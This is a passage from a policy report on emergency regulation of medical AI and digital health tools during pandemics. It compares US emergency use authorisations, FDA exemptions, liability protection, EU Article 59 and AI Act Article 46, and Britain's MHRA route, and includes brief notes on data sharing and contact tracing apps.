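- Keep an inventory of existing datasets, with ratings for quality and ease of access.
- Agree on common formats, and negotiate the terms for sharing data in advance.
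- Appoint *data stewards*, people in each organisation whose job is to arrange sharing and assess its risks.
- Rehearse with simulated epidemics to find out which data each stage requires.

They also want permanent funding, and better links between analysts and the officials who should use their results. Nobody has yet tested whether these arrangements would lead to better decisions in an emergency. The proposals for inventories and agreed formats are the easiest to defend, because they address the obstacles that the Turing Institute's participants described.

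*Digital pandemic preparedness*, a white paper by Kendall, Abeler-Dörner, Fraser and 18 others (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about contact tracing. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers urge significant ‘peacetime’ investment in contact tracing apps* reports that at least 90 countries deployed apps, with an estimated 600 million users. In some countries few people used them and they had no measurable effect, while in others uptake and benefits were large. Many apps arrived only after the first wave and shortly before vaccines. Engineers built the Bluetooth technology quickly, but problems of trust, privacy, fairness and integration with health services took longer to solve.

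Kendall and colleagues want countries to have apps ready from the first days of an outbreak, and the means to govern them. The apps would need to work with whatever testing was available, including home tests or symptom reports when laboratories were overloaded. Several of them built or advised on the apps of 2020, including Fraser and Jason Bay, who co-wrote the TraceTogether paper, so they have a stake in the technology's reputation. Their argument about timing is still hard to dispute, because the NHS app took more than six months to go from the first meeting to public release.

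Gould concludes that leaders should fix a project's brief before development begins, protect the team from new demands and avoid promising dates they can't meet. Oversight should also be set up in advance. An ethics board that existed before the emergency and was responsible for every version of a tool could have started work on the first day and stayed on after June.

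## What the law lets regulators waive in an emergency

Medical device regulators can keep a product off the market, while an ethics board may have no power to stop a project. When COVID-19 arrived, the United States, the European Union and Britain already had laws that, in an emergency, let regulators admit products to the market early. These laws differ a good deal in what they waive. Much of the software in American hospitals did not need a regulator's permission.

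### Emergency authorisation in the United States

An emergency use authorisation lets a company supply a medical product that the FDA has not approved or cleared, or supply an approved product for a new purpose. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets out the procedure:

1. A member of the cabinet determines that there is an emergency, or a significant risk of one. The health secretary did this for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020.
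2. The health secretary declares that the emergency justifies authorising a type of product. The declaration for medical devices came on 24 March.
3. A company applies, and the FDA decides on the secretary's behalf. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
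4. The FDA sets conditions. As far as practicable, users and patients must learn what is known and unknown about an unapproved product, patients must hear that they can refuse it, and the maker must report harm. The FDA can also order further studies and waive manufacturing standards.
5. The authorisation lasts until the secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes it.

The law's main concession is to accept that a product "may be effective". The FDA normally needs substantial evidence from well-controlled studies to approve a drug, but for an emergency authorisation it considers such studies only "if available". The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that this is a lower level of evidence (quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021).

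Under the law, using an authorised product also does not count as a clinical investigation, so the rules for research on unapproved products do not apply. The law leaves authorisation to the agency's discretion, which makes its decisions hard to challenge in court.

### The machine learning tools that got one

CLEWICU received an emergency authorisation in May 2020. It analyses the records of adults in intensive care and warns of breathing failure or dangerously low blood pressure up to eight hours ahead. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Patients* (2020) told patients that their hospital was using the system, that it could raise false alarms or miss a deterioration, and that it could not predict sudden events such as a blood clot in the lungs. It also said that software carries "no risk of direct physical harm". That is true, but the danger is that a doctor will act on a wrong prediction. The maker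 obtained ordinary clearance in early 2021, so in this case the authorisation let hospitals use the system until it passed normal review.

The fact sheet gave patients more information than most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did. Patients could learn about CLEWICU because the law made disclosure a condition of its authorisation. The Epic Deterioration Index was used for a similar purpose on ordinary wards without authorisation, so no such condition applied to it.

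In March 2021 the FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, which its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* calls the first screening device for COVID-19 based on machine learning. The armband measures the pulse in the upper arm for three to five minutes. A model then looks for patterns associated with abnormal blood clotting, which COVID-19 can cause, and the device shows a red, green or blue (inconclusive) light. Schools and workplaces could use it only on people without symptoms whose temperature was normal, as a second check at the door.

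The authorisation letter from the FDA (2021) describes two studies that compared the armband with PCR tests:

| Study | Infected people | Share with a red light | Uninfected people | Share with a green light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 69 | 98.6% | 398 | 94.5% |
| School | 7 | 100% | 412 | 100% |

These are excellent figures, but the school study included only seven infected people, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Even with all seven detected, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as about 60%. About 1.7% of the people in the school study were infected. If the armband performed there as it had in the hospital, it would show about 71 red lights per 1,000 people. Only 16 or 17 of them would be correct, and the rest would be false alarms.

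The FDA dealt with this uncertainty by requiring the company to run a further study once the armband was on sale. The company had to collect same-day PCR results for 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green ones within a year, with a first instalment after six months. The design was sensible because it would show how often each colour was right in everyday use. But schools could start turning people away at the door before the company had those results. The FDA also waived its rules on manufacturing quality but banned advertisements from calling the device safe or effective.

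At least two other machine learning tools received authorisations in 2020. Eko's ELEFT looked for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram, and Dascena's COViage predicted much the same complications as CLEWICU. None of the four tools diagnosed COVID-19 from a chest scan, a task for which developers had published hundreds of models.

### How the permission ends

In the United States, the COVID-19 "public health emergency" had two separate legal meanings. The general emergency expired on 11 May 2023. The declarations that supported the device authorisations continued, according to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*. On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that the circumstances no longer justified these declarations, and they will end on 26 December 2026. Any COVID-19 device authorisation still on the FDA's list will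 lapse on that date.

The notice period is 180 days because the FDA must, according to its *FAQs*, give companies reasonable time to deal with their unapproved products. For software, this mostly means getting ordinary clearance or switching it off.

The device declaration will have lasted six years and nine months. The law sets no fixed expiry date, although after one year the secretary must tell the maker in writing what is preventing normal approval. The FDA must also review each authorisation periodically. These duties put some pressure on companies to finish gathering their evidence, but a product can stay on sale under the lower standard long after patients stop needing it urgently.

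### Software that needed no authorisation

The FDA took a looser approach to medical imaging. In April 2020 it published an enforcement policy for X-ray, ultrasound and magnetic resonance systems and for image-analysis software. A company that significantly changes a cleared product ordinarily needs a new clearance. Under the policy, the FDA did not intend to object if companies skipped this step for certain changes to the uses, functions or software of cleared imaging products, provided the change created no undue risk.

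This let companies move faster but left no public record. An emergency authorisation produces a letter that names the product, summarises the evidence and lists the conditions, so outsiders can work out, as above, how many red lights might be wrong. The imaging policy produced no such letter for each product. The company judged for itself whether a change was safe enough, and hospitals had to rely largely on what the company told them.

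The FDA phased out the policy over 180 days, starting when the general emergency expired in May 2023. By 7 November 2023, companies had to meet the ordinary rules again. Those that had applied for clearance could generally keep supplying their products while the FDA reviewed their applications.

Hospital risk scores could avoid FDA review altogether, because in 2016 Congress removed some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, and it applies only if doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. Epic's index seems a doubtful fit because its weights are secret, but hospitals used it without FDA review. In September 2022 the FDA issued stricter guidance, under which software that gives time-critical warnings, such as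 sepsis alerts, would usually count as a device. It loosened parts of that guidance in January 2026.

The gap in the law matters more than the waivers for judging what happened in 2020, because no regulator had to decide whether the Epic index "may be effective" for COVID-19. If the index had needed an emergency authorisation, Epic would at least have had to submit evidence and tell doctors and patients what was unknown.

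### Protection from lawsuits

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 protects the makers, distributors and users of covered emergency products from liability, because companies may hesitate to supply a barely tested product if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The health secretary activated it for COVID-19 in March 2020, with effect from 4 February. People harmed by a covered product generally cannot sue for damages unless they can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, but they can apply to a federal compensation fund. In December 2024 the health department extended the protection to the end of 2029.

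The protection covers products meant to diagnose, prevent or treat the disease or its complications, if the FDA has approved or cleared them or authorised them for emergency use. CLEWICU and the Tiger Tech armband would qualify when people used them as authorised. A risk score that no regulator had examined probably would not, so an injured patient could still sue over it under ordinary law.

Tying the protection to regulatory review gives companies a reason to ask for that review. But the protection also removes much of the financial penalty for carelessness just when the FDA is accepting weaker evidence. A patient whose doctor missed a deterioration because of a faulty score would find it very hard to prove wilful misconduct. Keeping the maker careful then depends mostly on the conditions in the authorisation.

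### Two European routes

European law has one emergency exception for medical devices and another for other AI systems. A program that looks for COVID-19 on a CT scan is a medical device. Its maker normally has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements. For most diagnostic software, this assessment involves an independent body.

Article 59 of the Medical Devices Regulation lets a national authority allow a specific device onto the market before it has been through the conformity assessment. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2020), the request must be duly justified and the use of the device must be "in the interest of public health or patient safety or health". The article sets no minimum level of evidence. During the pandemic, the EU postponed most of the regulation until May 2021 but let countries use Article 59 from 24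 April 2020.

The permission is valid only in the country that grants it and, according to Van Raamsdonk and Loh (2023), only for a limited period. A country that permits a device for more than one patient must inform the Commission and the other member states, and in exceptional cases the Commission can extend the permission to the whole EU. Countries set their own procedures. Slovenia's regulator can take up to 60 days from a complete application, according to JAZMP's *national derogation*, which also covers a parallel rule for laboratory tests. Under that deadline, a hospital that applied on 6 March 2020 might have waited until 5 May.

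Some software that ranks patients is not a medical device. Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

*Article 46* of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, allow the use of a high-risk system for a limited period while its conformity assessment is still under way. The authority needs exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. This exception applies to systems such as one that prioritises patients in an emergency department without any clinical assessment or diagnosis, an example given in the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

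Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets an authority waive the usual assessment procedure for a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies this on the grounds that rapid access to new technology can be crucial for health and safety. But paragraph 3 of the article allows the waiver only if the authority concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include representative data, human oversight and suitable accuracy.

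Article 46 may save hardly any time for triage software. The Act normally lets the provider of such a system carry out the assessment itself, without an outside body. Under Article 46, the provider has to convince a public authority instead. A company that could do that would have almost finished the ordinary procedure. In March 2020, nobody had data on enough COVID-19 patients to show that a score was accurate.

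The authority must also notify the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. The Commission can then have the permission withdrawn. If there is an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities, but not ordinary hospitals, may start using a system first and ask for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

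Under paragraph 7, only the exceptions in medical device law apply to medical devices, so a diagnostic program must use Article 59. The same seems to hold for a triage tool that is also a device, although Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that such a tool has to satisfy both laws in normal times.

| Tool | Emergency route in the EU |
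|---|---|
| Program that looks for COVID-19 on CT scans | Article 59 |
| Program that orders an emergency department's queue without clinical assessment | Article 46 |
| Triage program that also gives clinical guidance on each patient | Article 59 |
| Border system that estimates travellers' infection risk, like Eva | Probably Article 46, since the Act lists health-risk assessments of people entering a country |
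| General epidemic forecast | Probably neither, since general forecasting is outside point 5(d) |

Oddly, this means a program that diagnoses patients could enter use under Article 59 without proof that it meets the usual requirements, while one that only sorts a queue would have to meet them all.

The exception in Article 46 has little effect yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

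The same amendment lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. That removes one obstacle to the between-group comparisons that Leslie and colleagues wanted. The amendment does not require most organisations to use the data this way, so a hospital can still choose not to check for bias.

### Britain's exceptional-use route

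In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 allow the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to authorise a device that lacks the usual safety marking if this is in the interest of protecting health. As with Article 59, the applicant has to justify the request, but the law doesn't set a required level of evidence. The MHRA can attach conditions and an end date.

Its best-known use in the pandemic was for a rapid test, not software. In December 2020 the MHRA authorised the NHS self-test kit, which used a test made by Innova. In June 2021 the FDA told Americans to stop using Innova's test, partly because of doubts about its accuracy. The MHRA reviewed the risks and extended its own authorisation to the end of August. Two experienced regulators reached opposite decisions about essentially the same product, which shows how much a flexible legal standard leaves to judgement.

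Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, so a triage program that is not a medical device needs no special approval that regulators could waive. Data protection and equality law still apply.

### The international agreements

In 2024, countries amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Most of the amendments took effect in September 2025. The amendments create a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and call for fairer access to health products, but they contain no specific rules on AI.

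The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 asks countries to strengthen their regulators and prepare for emergency authorisations. It has no article on AI either, and it is not yet in force. Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026) reports that negotiators were still working on an annex about sharing virus samples in September 2026. Countries can sign the agreement only once the annex is complete, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

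The United Nations scheduled a high-level meeting on pandemics for 25 September 2026. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) described the draft declaration as short on practical plans. Debate before the meeting centred on unequal access to care and the unfinished annex, not software. For AI in health, countries therefore have WHO's 2021 principles, which are not binding.

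### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who decides | Evidence needed | Monitoring | When permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency authorisation | FDA, after a declaration by the health secretary | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that benefits outweigh risks | Reports of harm, sometimes a follow-up study | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it |
| US imaging policy | The company | No undue risk from the change | No required follow-up study for each product | November 2023 |
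| US scores outside device review | The hospital | None set by device law | None set by device law | No end date |
| EU Article 59 | National device authority | A justified request in the interest of health | Conditions set by the authority | After a limited period |
| EU Article 46 | National AI authority, subject to the Commission | Compliance with the high-risk requirements | The AI Act's ordinary monitoring duties | After a limited period, while the assessment is completed |
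| British exceptional use | MHRA | A justified request in the interest of health | Conditions set by the MHRA | On the date the MHRA sets |

The American authorisation comes closest to WHO's monitored emergency use of unproven drugs, since both allow early access in return for disclosure and further evidence. It is weaker in that a company does not have to show that research cannot start immediately. The imaging policy allows early use with few safeguards, and the exemption for hospital scores leaves even fewer.

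Article 46 fits London and Kimmelman's view, because it does not lower the standard a system must meet in an emergency. Article 59 and the British route could fit either view, because they allow an official to demand external validation before granting a request or to accept a developer's own figures.

None of these regimes fully adopts ethics with urgency. The American conditions on disclosure and follow-up cover part of it, but the law does not require an independent overseer in each hospital or a check on how a tool treats different groups. A regulator could add this check to an authorisation without new legislation by requiring separate follow-up results for each group.
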